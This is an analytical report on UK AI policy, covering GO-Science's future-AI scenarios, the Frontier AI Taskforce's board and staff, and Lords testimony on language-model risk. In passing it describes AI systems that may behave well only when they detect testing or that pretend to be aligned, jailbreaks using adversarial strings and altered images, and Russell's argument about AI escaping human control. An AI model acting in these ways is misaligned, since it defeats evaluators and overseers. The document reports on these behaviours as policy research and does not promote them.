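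In *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, a large laboratory launches a system it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system passes every agreed check, but its evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it detects that they are testing it. Most people are happy with their AI assistants, and the economy is growing.

In *AI Disappoints*, progress slows. Systems still make factual errors and struggle with multi-step tasks, many businesses never learn to use them well, and investors move on to fusion and quantum computing.

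The Government Office for Science scored the scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each uncertainty. A high score for access means models are open.

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable | Workforce | Wild West | Knife Edge | Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global co-operation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

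No scenario scores above 3 for global co-operation, and GO-Science deliberately left out any largely favourable future. It wanted officials to test new policies on the scenarios, so it assumed that the British government would introduce no new ones. Because most of the experts thought that a good outcome would need government intervention, scenarios without it had to be difficult.

The 2026 edition weakens this reasoning. It also assumes no intervention by the British government, yet the Government Office for Science added a largely favourable scenario, *Augmented Growth*, "to help provide a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". In it, allied countries agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents, people keep control of most tasks, and the economy booms. GO-Science could have written something similar in 2023. Because it didn't, officials had no scenario for testing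 whether a policy would needlessly hold back a technology that was turning out well.

The omission also makes it hard to interpret a finding from the public discussions of the scenarios that GO-Science commissioned. Participants put safety ahead of capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, but this may be partly because the five scenarios were chosen for their problems.

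### The permanent secretaries and Whitehall

McLean's office first tried the scenarios on Friday 24 November 2023 with permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run the ministries. They had set aside a day to think about AI and split into three groups to discuss the scenarios. Four days later, McLean described the session to the Communications and Digital Select Committee and joked that it was "not a proper experiment", since there were no replicates.

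Lord Hall asked which scenario had made them think hardest. McLean thought it was probably the Wild West, in which there is "an anthill of LLM providers" instead of four or five companies that a government could discipline. One participant was content to leave the matter to the market, while another thought regulators would have to design AI systems to regulate the others. McLean's least favourite was AI Disappoints, in which nobody solves the problem of models making things up and everyone goes back to spreadsheets and Google.

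She was speaking from memory, and her account of the Wild West scenario differed from the written one. She described open models becoming the best available, which happens in Unpredictable Advanced AI. In the written Wild West, big laboratories, start-ups and open-source developers compete side by side. The difference matters for policy because a government facing many mediocre systems mainly has a policing problem, but if open models are at the frontier, it cannot rely on the large laboratories to keep dangerous abilities out of reach.

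In October 2023, GO-Science promised to publish the full report shortly. The report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. GO-Science acknowledged that it had developed the scenarios quickly for the summit, that it might have missed some evidence, and that parts could soon go out of date.

McLean had hoped to take the scenarios "right across Whitehall", and the Government Office for Science reports that departments have since used them widely to test policies. The office has an interest in saying so, but thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to workshops for the 2026 edition, so the method does have users. University researchers who reviewed or advised on the new edition include Michael Wooldridge and Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford and Diane Coyle of Cambridge.

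GO-Science describes only one case in detail, that of the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted three of the 2026 scenarios to hospitals and social care. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics to check whether the results were credible. It chose only scenarios that assume high AI capability, because it thought the question for the health service was how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That choice was a judgement about likelihood, which GO-Science had declined to make. The case study describes how the department adapted the scenarios but does not mention any policy that changed as a result.

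### The judgements of 2023 in late 2026

Alongside the scenarios, GO-Science made statements about what AI could do in 2023 and what experts expected next, and these statements can be right or wrong.

Its example of an autonomous agent was AutoGPT, a program that used GPT-4 to break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) could not verify a claim on a blog that AutoGPT had built an app by itself, and other users found that it often got stuck in a loop. By February 2026, according to figures from the evaluator METR that GO-Science cites, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, up from about four minutes in March 2024. That is a doubling roughly every three months, much faster than the doubling every seven months that GO-Science gives elsewhere in the same report, from research published in 2025.

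METR counts a task as one a model can do if the model succeeds about half the time, and its figures cover software, where success is easy to check. An agent that can complete a 12-hour programming task may still do badly at a shorter job that involves awkward people and unclear instructions. Even so, getting stuck in loops is no longer the main limit on what agents can do.

In mathematics, the models of 2023 solved some difficult problems but failed at very simple ones. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the best-known open problems. The Government Office for Science says one reason models have improved so much at mathematics and programming is that a computer can often check the answer, so developers can give a model reliable feedback on a huge number of attempts. Forming a hypothesis or designing an experiment is harder to check, and progress there has been slower. Models also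 still make things up, so the problem that worried McLean is smaller but remains.

The experts were right about open models in a narrow sense. Most of those GO-Science consulted in 2023 did not expect open-source models to catch up with the leading laboratories, which had far more money, data and computing power, and closed models do still lead. But GO-Science estimates that an equally capable *open-weight* model follows only about three months later. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data and code private. A three-month delay may matter to competing companies, but it makes little difference to a government worried about misuse, which has only that long to prepare before a new ability is available to almost anyone.

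GO-Science warned about a shortage of data, citing an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026. In the new edition, it writes that public text written by people may run out before 2030. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but the expected shortage has not stopped progress. Developers now also use synthetic data, images and video, and training in which models learn by trial and error. GO-Science had already mentioned synthetic data, images and video as possible solutions in 2023.

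Its predictions about specific companies were less accurate. In 2023 it predicted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta would do most frontier development in the near future, and suggested that Amazon and Apple might join them within 18 months. In 2026 it lists the leading developers as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

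### Which parts of the scenarios have appeared

Some but not all features of each scenario were visible by 2026. Most of the evidence in the table comes from the Government Office for Science's new edition.

| Scenario | Visible by 2026 | Not visible by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Agents that carry out long tasks; a largely automated cyber-espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic | Open models ahead of the large laboratories |
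| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Slower hiring for entry-level jobs and those exposed to AI; rivalry between states | Firm evidence that AI caused the slowdown; a retreat to narrow systems |
| AI "Wild West" | Advanced models from China; AI-assisted fraud and espionage | Capability that is only moderate |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very wide public use; models that deceive people or pretend to be aligned | General agreement that a system is AGI |
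| AI Disappoints | Patchy use by businesses; continuing factual errors | Stalled progress; investors leaving |

The full report also suggested turning points in 2025 that might lead to particular scenarios. In the path to Unpredictable Advanced AI, a conflict disrupts the supply of chips and open-source researchers learn to manage with less computing power. In January 2025, three months before the report came out, DeepSeek released a system that it had trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent. In the path to AI Disrupts the Workforce, a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems. The largest technology companies instead more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 and kept building general systems.

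The closest match so far is probably the Knife Edge combined with the open models of the Wild West. GO-Science had said that the real future would mix elements of all five scenarios, so a mixture is not evidence against them. Nor is it strong evidence for them, since five varied scenarios were bound to get many details right between them. A better test is whether they covered a wide enough range and drew officials' attention to anything important that the experts had not expected.

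The scenarios held up on China. An official who had worked through the "Wild West" scenario would have had to consider British businesses using advanced models from an authoritarian state, and whether those models might be used for spying. Relying on the 2023 list of companies would instead have prepared the official for a frontier run by a few American firms and Google DeepMind.

The lowest-capability scenario, AI Disappoints, underestimated progress. In it, systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision, but AI had passed that point in software by early 2026. The Government Office for Science replaced it with *Slow Burn*, explaining that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". In the new edition, even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026. *Open Frontier*, the successor to the Wild West, scores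 1 on capability, down from its predecessor's 3, because it now represents a slowdown.

GO-Science also changed its view of self-improving AI. In the full report of the first scenarios, it treated superintelligence, reached by a system that repeatedly improves itself, as a "wildcard" that was possible but not likely by 2030. The 2026 edition includes *Take-Off* as one of its five main scenarios. In this scenario, AI research carried out by AI leads to rapid self-improvement, and the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. *Take-Off* replaces the Knife Edge and has a safety score of 1, compared with 4 for the Knife Edge.

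## The Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board and its academic staff

GO-Science had warned that independent experts generally could not examine the inner workings of frontier models. The government wanted the Frontier AI Taskforce to close that gap with its own research team, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic promised the team deep access to their models. In the Taskforce's first progress report (2023), its chair, Ian Hogarth, argued that a neutral third party had to develop the safety tests because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework".

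Scientists could work with the Taskforce as advisers, consultants or staff. Members of its external board only advised. A consultant spent a few months helping to plan the research. Researchers who joined the staff designed and ran the tests inside DSIT, under ministers. Hogarth announced people in all three roles in one document on 7 September 2023, although a board member might spend a few hours on the Taskforce's work while a research director might choose its experiments.

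### The seven members of the board

| Member | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit; formerly head of language model alignment at OpenAI |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
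| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security; formerly a venture capital investor |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner; chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board; the prime minister's joint representative for the summit; chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research |

Bengio is the only board member for whom the announcement lists a university post. Stokes-Lampard has taught general practice at the University of Birmingham, but Hogarth introduced her as a practising doctor and a leader of her profession. Bengio was the board's only university AI researcher, and his university was in Canada.

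The government's descriptions of the board varied. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023) quotes Hogarth as saying that its members came from "academia, industry and government". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that three weeks later Viscount Camrose, a minister at DSIT, told the Lords that they came from the national security community, industry and the third sector. Camrose did not mention universities, though he may have been counting Bengio under the third sector because of Mila.

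"Academic advisory board" would be a poor name for the taskforce's board, because four of its seven members already had roles in government. Collins, Keast-Butler and van Someren were serving officials, and Clifford was representing the prime minister in preparations for the summit. The principles that allow independent scientific advisers such as Bengio to contradict policy in public do not cover civil servants such as Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ.

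### Why the board included security officials

Hogarth explained to the Communications and Digital Select Committee on 12 September 2023 why the board combined AI researchers with security officials. An AI system that is good at writing software can also help with cyberattacks, and one that is good at biology can make a biological attack easier. Until then, companies had been trying to assess these dangers with no link to the officials who had spent their careers on them. He thought Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had never sat on an advisory board together before.

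A machine learning professor can measure whether a model answers questions about viruses, but may not know which answers would help an attacker. Officials who know this often cannot publish it. Donelan (2023) made a similar point about the Taskforce's successor in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, writing that only governments could run tests related to national security because these require very sensitive knowledge.

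The drawback of this membership is that the board will tend to look first at the threats its members already deal with. Baroness Harding noticed that it had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she thought Hogarth was building a team from a single discipline. She reminded him that Mary Warnock, whose report shaped Britain's law on fertility treatment and embryo research, was a philosopher rather than a biologist.

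Hogarth asked for patience, since he had been in the job for only 11 weeks and would announce more members. He said he had chosen Stokes-Lampard because she knew what happened when patients arrived having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. He put security first because the harm could be large and come soon, and gave the example of the WannaCry ransomware attack, which had cost the NHS £90 million and shut down processes at more than 80 trusts.

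That is a fair defence of the order of work, but it doesn't address the gap Harding pointed out, since one doctor cannot speak for everyone AI might affect. The Taskforce did broaden its staff and partnerships. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, were to join on secondment to develop social evaluations, and by the end of October Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the machine learning ethics team at Twitter, was working on societal impacts. The board seems to have changed less, as later official descriptions name only people from the original seven.

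Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, supported the Taskforce but wondered why its security work was not in the Ministry of Defence. He said an organisation can take in new technical knowledge by placing experts among the people who have the problem, as Amazon did when he worked there, or by gathering them in a central group. A central group learns quickly but struggles to spread what it knows. Lawrence had chaired a group that suggested projects to the Taskforce on DSIT's behalf, so some academic ideas reached it without going through the board. His group had no defence project to suggest, because the defence community was hard for outsiders to work with.

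### What is public about the board's work

As far as the government has disclosed, the board had no executive power. The Taskforce was part of DSIT, whose permanent secretary was responsible for its spending and whose ministers answered for it in Parliament. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. Camrose told the Lords that the board would "help to guide" safety research before the summit, which could mean anything from choosing the experiments to commenting on a finished plan.

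In October 2023 an MP asked DSIT for the terms of reference of the Taskforce and of the AI Council, an older group of advisers. Paul Scully, a minister, replied that council members had served fixed terms of up to three years (Parallel Parliament, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023). He did not give terms of reference for the Taskforce or say whether any council members belonged to it, which the MP had also asked.

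The government does not appear to have published terms of reference, minutes or meeting dates for the board, or to have released the board's advice in response to an information request. Outsiders cannot tell how often it met, whether Bengio and the security officials disagreed, or whether Hogarth ever changed a plan because of it. The reasons for keeping some of its discussions secret hardly apply to a list of meeting dates. DSIT did publish Hogarth's outside interests and the dates of his appointments.

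Another advisory board in the same department worked more openly. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a DSIT unit that worked on how public bodies use data and AI, had eight outside advisers. They were appointed through the standard public appointments process, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, and their minutes are public. On 5 September 2023, two days before Hogarth's announcement, they warned that "AI safety" was ambiguous and that the summit needed a clear definition. The centre's staff replied that, for the Taskforce and the summit, "safety" referred to long-term frontier risks.

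A week later Hogarth told the Lords that cyberattacks and biological attacks were urgent problems, so the ambiguity the advisers had found was real. Outsiders know only from the minutes that the advisers raised it two months before the summit.

The government closed that board the same month without a public announcement. Lawrence, its interim chair, told The Record that nobody had spoken to him about it beforehand. DSIT replied that the members had served a fixed term and that it would now consult a wider group of experts "beyond a formal Board structure". It had already given the same explanation for ending the AI Council. Within a few months, the government had disbanded two advisory bodies with known rules and set up another without publishing its rules.

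### The academics who worked inside

Yarin Gal, an associate professor at Oxford, held the Taskforce's most senior scientific job, research director. He kept his university post, where he led a group working on applied and theoretical machine learning. Holding a university post together with one in government or at an AI company is called a *dual affiliation*. This arrangement helped the Taskforce recruit someone who might not have given up a permanent academic job, but it also raises a question about how independent such a person can be. A research director can decide which tests a team runs, so Gal was better placed than anyone on the board to turn academic opinion into government work.

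David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who led a research group on deep learning and AI alignment, helped to scope the research programme before the summit. Computer Weekly described his role as consultative. Scoping means deciding which questions a programme will try to answer, so a consultant who does it well may influence the programme more than a board member who serves much longer. By 30 October the Taskforce had prepared demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. No published document shows which of these topics, if any, Krueger proposed.

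Nitarshan Rajkumar was the most junior of the academics and the first to arrive. In April 2023, two months before Hogarth became chair, he paused his PhD to join DSIT after Donelan recruited him. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety, and later described him as the technology secretary's AI policy adviser. Hogarth was a colleague trying to attract more recruits when he wrote about Rajkumar's influence, but it is plausible that a doctoral student who worked for the minister every day had more influence on policy than a famous professor on an advisory board.

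Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined after the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In February, Hogarth (2024) announced him in *AI Safety Institute* as a research director in charge of work on societal impacts. Because he studies the human mind, his appointment partly answered Harding's complaint about a single discipline. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a team at Google DeepMind, became a research director at the same time.

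Universities supplied only some of the Taskforce's expertise. Its early recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, two AI safety non-profits and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. Jade Leung, who had an Oxford doctorate on AI governance, joined directly from OpenAI in October. The 11 partner organisations named in the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) were companies and non-profits, such as RAND and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and none was a university. The Taskforce's main institutional link with a British university was its support for DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer on which Taskforce researchers would be able to run larger experiments.

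### Measuring expertise in years

Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of work on frontier AI. In June, Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher and had three years of experience. Hogarth reported a total of 50 years in September and 150 at the end of October. He and DSIT also gave headcounts at various times.

| Date | Combined experience | Researchers |
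|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 |
| September 2023 | 50 years | 10 |
| October 2023 | 150 years | 14 |
| February 2024 | – | 23 |
| May 2024 | – | more than 30 |

The figure of 14 comes from an undated ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, apparently from October 2023, so it may be some weeks older than the figure of 150 years.

The two measures give different impressions of how the team grew that autumn. Ten people with 50 years of experience between them average five each. If the team had only 14 members at the end of October, the four newcomers must have brought 100 years, or 25 each, which is hard to believe in a field where large language models were only a few years old. If it already had 23, its total in February, the 13 newcomers would have needed just under eight years each. Either recruitment sped up sharply in the last weeks before the summit, or the Taskforce had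 begun counting people or experience more generously.

Hogarth did not define frontier experience in either report. Adding up years of experience also makes one person with 20 years equal to four people with five each, and may give a part-time professor as much weight as a full-time engineer. The total doesn't show whether the team could find a dangerous capability in a model, or whether ministers would listen if the team found one.

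The measure did address what Hogarth considered the hardest problem, persuading experts to work for the government at all. He told the Lords that private companies were offering candidates ten times as much. In September he had promised to hold himself to this measure, and he reported on it again seven weeks later. The team had not yet published any test results, so there was little else it could count.

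The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our fourth progress report* (2024) gives the number of researchers rather than their total years of experience, and describes tests of publicly available models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. By May 2024, AISI had found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on these models. It had also released Inspect, its software for running such tests, for anyone to use. Other scientists can check this kind of work, unlike a total of years of experience.

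### The board and the universities after 2023

Donelan told the Lords committee on 2 November 2023 that the Taskforce was becoming a more permanent body, AISI, which would inform policy but not regulate or determine regulation. The advisory board carried over, and in May 2024 Hogarth thanked its members, describing them as national security, technical and other specialists. That month Camrose said that AISI would publish its findings where appropriate, taking account of proprietary, sensitive and national security information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These exceptions gave AISI a reason to withhold some of its research as well as its board's advice.

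In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The advisory board's membership in 2023 had already shown an emphasis on security.

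The board still existed in 2026, at least nominally. In the middle of the year, the AI Security Institute's website had one sentence about it, which described its members as "national security and machine learning leaders" and named only Bengio, who by then had also chaired the international scientific report. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) listed Clifford as the board's vice-chair in January. He has since taken a job at Anthropic. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister in September, objected to Clifford remaining chair of ARIA but did not mention the advisory board. It is unclear whether he is still a member of the advisory board.

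It is also unclear who chairs AISI. Hogarth's last listed term, for 10 days' work a year, ran until December 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists it among ended appointments, but AISI's website still named him as chair in mid-2026. Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser on AI, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His predecessor returned to GCHQ. By November AISI was part of the Cabinet Office, after the government scrapped DSIT.

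AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, and some of its senior people still also work at universities. Summerfield was still a research director in mid-2026. Leung, by then chief technology officer, became vice-chair in the autumn and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

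Most university researchers are now most likely to connect with the AI Security Institute (AISI) through a grant. *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, published by AISI, describes a programme to protect infrastructure and public services from AI-related failures. AISI received more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profits, and awarded 20 projects up to £200,000 each. A separate Challenge Fund offers grants of the same size to researchers anywhere in the world.

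The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities, is much larger. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, averaging roughly £450,000 each. These schemes can support far more academics than an advisory board has seats for, and let them work on a problem for months instead of commenting on someone else's plan. But AISI and its partners choose which problems to fund, and a grant does not in itself give a researcher any say in what AISI tests or tells ministers.

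## What university witnesses told the House of Lords about the risks of language models

Scientists who appeared before the Lords committee gave their advice in public and had to defend it under questioning, whereas the Taskforce's board advised in private. On 19 September 2023 the chair, Baroness Stowell, asked two professors of computer science whether large language models posed a limited risk or an existential one. They agreed about the models that existed then but disagreed about what the government should do next.

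### The inquiry and its university witnesses

The inquiry looked only one to three years ahead. Stowell told the opening session that members wanted to look at "the here and now" and hoped their report would serve as a case study for other kinds of AI. According to the inquiry's final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and had the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as its specialist adviser.

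Nine of the witnesses came from universities, counting Phil Blunsom, whom the committee listed only by his company post.

| Date in 2023 | Witness | University | Main subject of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Neil Lawrence | Cambridge | Trends, and the role of government |
| 19 September | Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Risks |
| 19 September | Phil Blunsom | Oxford (also chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models) | Risks |
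| 17 October | Wendy Hall | Southampton | Government strategy |
| 17 October | Muffy Calder | Glasgow | Government strategy |
| 24 October | Anu Bradford | Columbia | Regulation in other countries |
| 24 October | Mark MacCarthy | Georgetown | Regulation in other countries |
| 7 November | Hayleigh Bosher | Brunel | Copyright |
| 8 November | John McDermid | York | Open and closed models; safety testing |

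The Communications and Digital Select Committee heard Bradford and MacCarthy together. Both are specialists in law and policy, as is Bosher. The six scientists and engineers said more about how dangerous the technology might be.

University researchers also sent about one in seven of the roughly 120 written submissions. Krook, Williams and colleagues wrote one of these, *AI large language models inquiry*, on behalf of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a £30 million research programme run mainly from Southampton.

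The three-year limit made it easier for witnesses to agree, because someone who expects a disaster in ten years and someone who expects none can both say that the risk over the next three years is low. But a new regulator takes years to set up, so a later danger may still require action during those three years.

### What Russell and Blunsom agreed on

Blunsom told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that an existential risk was a risk of extinction and a limited risk was anything less. Under this definition, a war or an engineered pandemic that left survivors would count as limited. The committee's final report used a table from the government's National Risk Register in which a "limited" event kills between 9 and 40 people. A reader who applies that definition to Blunsom's testimony will think he was much less worried than he was.

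Some existential scenarios depend on a superintelligence, a system more intelligent than humans that could use its advantage to end humanity. Blunsom did not see "a strong existential risk" from language models that would call for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation and climate change, though he did not say the risk was zero. A danger could rank well below nuclear proliferation and still deserve a research programme, so ministers could use his comparison to decide what to put first, but not how much to spend on the rest.

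Russell said he "would not completely disagree" about the language models of the time. He thought they were not on the direct path to superintelligence, though they were a piece of the puzzle.

Blunsom also said that nobody should rely on a language model for medical treatment or any other decision where a wrong answer could do serious harm. When Baroness Harding called this a big statement, he conceded that a model might help someone choose shoes. Russell added that OpenAI itself told customers not to use its systems for high-stakes purposes. Both men named disinformation and national security among the most pressing risks and thought governments were short of technical experts.

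Blunsom expected people to learn the limits of language models as they had learned those of search engines, which many users in the 1990s had trusted too much. People seem likely to learn to allow for ordinary mistakes, but this does less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a fraudster or terrorist who learns a model's limits may also learn how to get round them.

Russell thought existing safeguards were too weak to prevent this. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, human trainers penalise answers it should not give. Several research groups, including his own, had found that an unintelligible string of characters at the start of a question could make a model ignore this training. A picture of the Eiffel Tower with invisible alterations had the same effect. Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation company Logically, told the same hearing that 85% of the disinformation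 prompts his company tried got past the models' safeguards.

These results fit Blunsom's view that the models of 2023 posed a limited risk, since a model that contains little information useful to a terrorist does little damage when its safeguards fail. They also gave Russell a reason to worry about later models, because more capable systems with equally weak safeguards would be more dangerous.

### The missing piece

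Russell's case for existential risk depended mostly on the ability of AI systems to plan. He argued that a system would need to make and carry out long-term plans before it could use its intelligence to overcome human resistance. Language models could not make and carry out such plans in 2023.

He used AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, to illustrate the difficulty. AlphaGo beats people by looking 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot may have to send a command to its motors every thousandth of a second, so 70 steps cover less than a tenth of a second. A plan for one hour would take 3.6 million steps, far more than any method that searches move by move could handle.

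People manage through what Russell called hierarchical abstraction. A witness decides to attend a hearing, then to catch a train, and only later which foot to put forward. Each decision covers a long stretch of time, and the details can wait. If researchers learned how to build this ability into machines, Russell expected the machines to become much more useful and much more dangerous. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. He was more cautious, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20. (AI agents have since learned to carry out software tasks that take a person many hours, so this piece is no longer wholly missing.)

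Russell's other premise was that people cannot state everything they want, since planning alone would not make a system hostile. If someone gives a system an objective that leaves out something important, the system pursues it to a result nobody intended, perhaps using up the oxygen in the atmosphere or changing the planet's temperature to suit itself. People discover the omission too late to correct it.

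This argument did not apply neatly to ChatGPT. Later in the hearing, Russell complained that ChatGPT did not count as AI under the OECD's definition, which required human-defined objectives. A chatbot with no stated objective cannot go wrong by pursuing one too literally. The argument does apply once developers build a language model into an agent that works towards a goal, which is presumably part of what Russell meant by a piece of the puzzle.

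Russell then suggested that AI systems in conversation with hundreds of millions of people might shift public opinion without anyone intending it. This would require neither a superintelligence nor a long-term plan. Economists have shown something similar in markets, where simple learning algorithms competing as sellers can learn to keep prices far above cost without communicating with each other. Russell suggested that the AI systems might make people care less about climate change, or make Western countries and China more hostile until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths replied that this had "frightened the life out of me".

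Russell's link between chatbots and nuclear war was speculative, and the pricing research is weak support for it. A pricing algorithm can learn to raise prices because it earns more when they rise. Russell did not identify a similar reward that would lead chatbots to encourage international hostility, or offer evidence of how far they could change people's opinions. A company might create such a reward by accident if it trained its chatbot to hold people's attention, since anger holds attention. That would be a reason to study how companies train their chatbots.

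### Where they parted

Lord Young asked both professors whether they worried about unknown unknowns. Russell answered that people were creating systems more powerful than themselves and expecting to have power over them for ever. Blunsom said that scientists found unknowns fascinating, and that researchers already had a good sense of what caused problems such as hallucination, in which a model generates made-up information. He thought companies concentrated on the limits of their products while universities studied longer-term and hypothetical possibilities.

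Blunsom supported the White Paper's plan to rely on existing regulators. He wanted those regulators to know what to ask about a new product, perhaps with help from a central pool of experts. He also wanted the public to learn that a convincing video might be fake. Russell wanted a separate national body with its own regulatory powers. It would ban some kinds of deepfake, forbid machines to impersonate people, and set limits that no developer could cross. He also wanted experts in day-to-day advisory jobs because, he said, "having hearings with us is good" but not enough.

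When asked about a national body, Blunsom said he did not have a different view from Russell, but he took no position on whether the body should be a regulator. He thought clearer rules on intellectual property would help AI companies, and he regretted that one company had come to dominate internet search in the West.

Blunsom and Russell disagreed mainly about which systems the government should prepare for. Blunsom was classifying a product that already existed, and he concluded that regulators should deal with its uses. Russell was thinking about future systems that might include that product. He thought work on making them safe had to start at once, because nobody yet knew how to do it and progress might take anywhere from five years to more than 20.

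Russell's conclusion requires only a reasonable chance that progress will be fast enough for the dangerous systems to arrive before the safety methods and the regulator are ready. But officials acting on it in 2023 would have been using scarce experts to write rules for machines that nobody had designed. Some measures avoid this problem because they are useful whichever professor is right. For example, a regulator that employs people who understand AI can work on fraud now and on autonomous systems later.

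Peers returned to the subject before the three years were up. Hansard (2026) records a debate on 8 January in which Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and cited a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might evade human control. Three weeks later peers debated an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI*, the Liberal Democrat peer Clement-Jones (2026) described that discussion as extremely profound. These debates are evidence that some peers had become more worried, but not that Russell's forecast was right.

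### Lawrence on who controls the machines

A week before Russell and Blunsom appeared, Neil Lawrence gave the Communications and Digital Select Committee a different account of the danger. He disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and preferred to call a language model a "human analogue machine". An analogue machine represents one thing with another that behaves similarly. His example was the MONIAC, a device in the Science Museum that models the British economy with flowing water. If its operator changes a tax rate, different tanks fill up. In Lawrence's view, a language model similarly contains quantities that correspond to human ways of thinking, because developers build it from an enormous amount of human writing.

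The committee's report described language models more plainly, as systems that learn relationships between pieces of data and predict sequences. It cited written evidence from Plamen Angelov and others at Lancaster University and elsewhere in Europe. Blunsom insisted that language models do not reason like people, which is hard to reconcile with Lawrence's "simulation of the human mind". The two professors' advice was still much the same for users. Lawrence pointed out that people expect a computer to be logical and therefore correct, but a model trained on human data makes mistakes that come from the data.

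Lawrence did not discuss extinction directly. While explaining why earlier attempts to build language systems out of grammar and logic had failed, he said that no form of universal intelligence could ever dominate. If true, this is a reason to doubt that a machine could be better than people at everything, but it is less reassuring about a machine that is better at only a few things, such as planning and breaking into computers.

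Lawrence was more concerned that software engineers and the companies that employ them had "an incredible amount of power over Governments". He compared the engineers to the scribes of the ancient world, who controlled writing when few others could read, and brought a model of a cuneiform tablet recording corn yields as an illustration. He wanted a car parts manufacturer in Rotherham or a hospital to be able to use the technology for its own purposes.

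He began his explanation of how harm arises with the business model. A company that sells advertising needs people's attention, so it builds systems to hold it. On social media these systems were simple, and engineers could often explain how each one worked. But at very large scale they produced echo chambers and spread misinformation, which nobody could have predicted from the individual models. Inspecting a model before release might not reveal this kind of harm, because it comes from how millions of people use the product and how the company makes money.

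Lawrence thought companies paid by subscription would have more reason to give people what they wanted in the long term. He probably overstated the difference, since a subscription business also profits when its customers cannot stop using the product. He admitted he had no clear answers.

Lawrence also rejected the argument, which he attributed to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, that democracies can be secure only by backing large technology companies. If those companies were in control, he said, the result would be "autocracy by the back door". Russell's proposals face the same problem. Proving that a model is safe costs money, and the largest companies have most of it, so a strict licensing system might reduce the danger from unsafe models but give those companies more control.

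### Hall and Calder on present harms

On 17 October, at the Communications and Digital Select Committee, Lord Lipsey put the case for precaution to Wendy Hall. He said that a huge meteor is very unlikely to hit the earth, but people take the possibility seriously because the effect would be so great. He asked whether the government had avoided addressing the remote possibility that AI would "massacre the whole human race". Hall replied that it would not, and that Lipsey could rest assured it would not happen "in our lifetimes".

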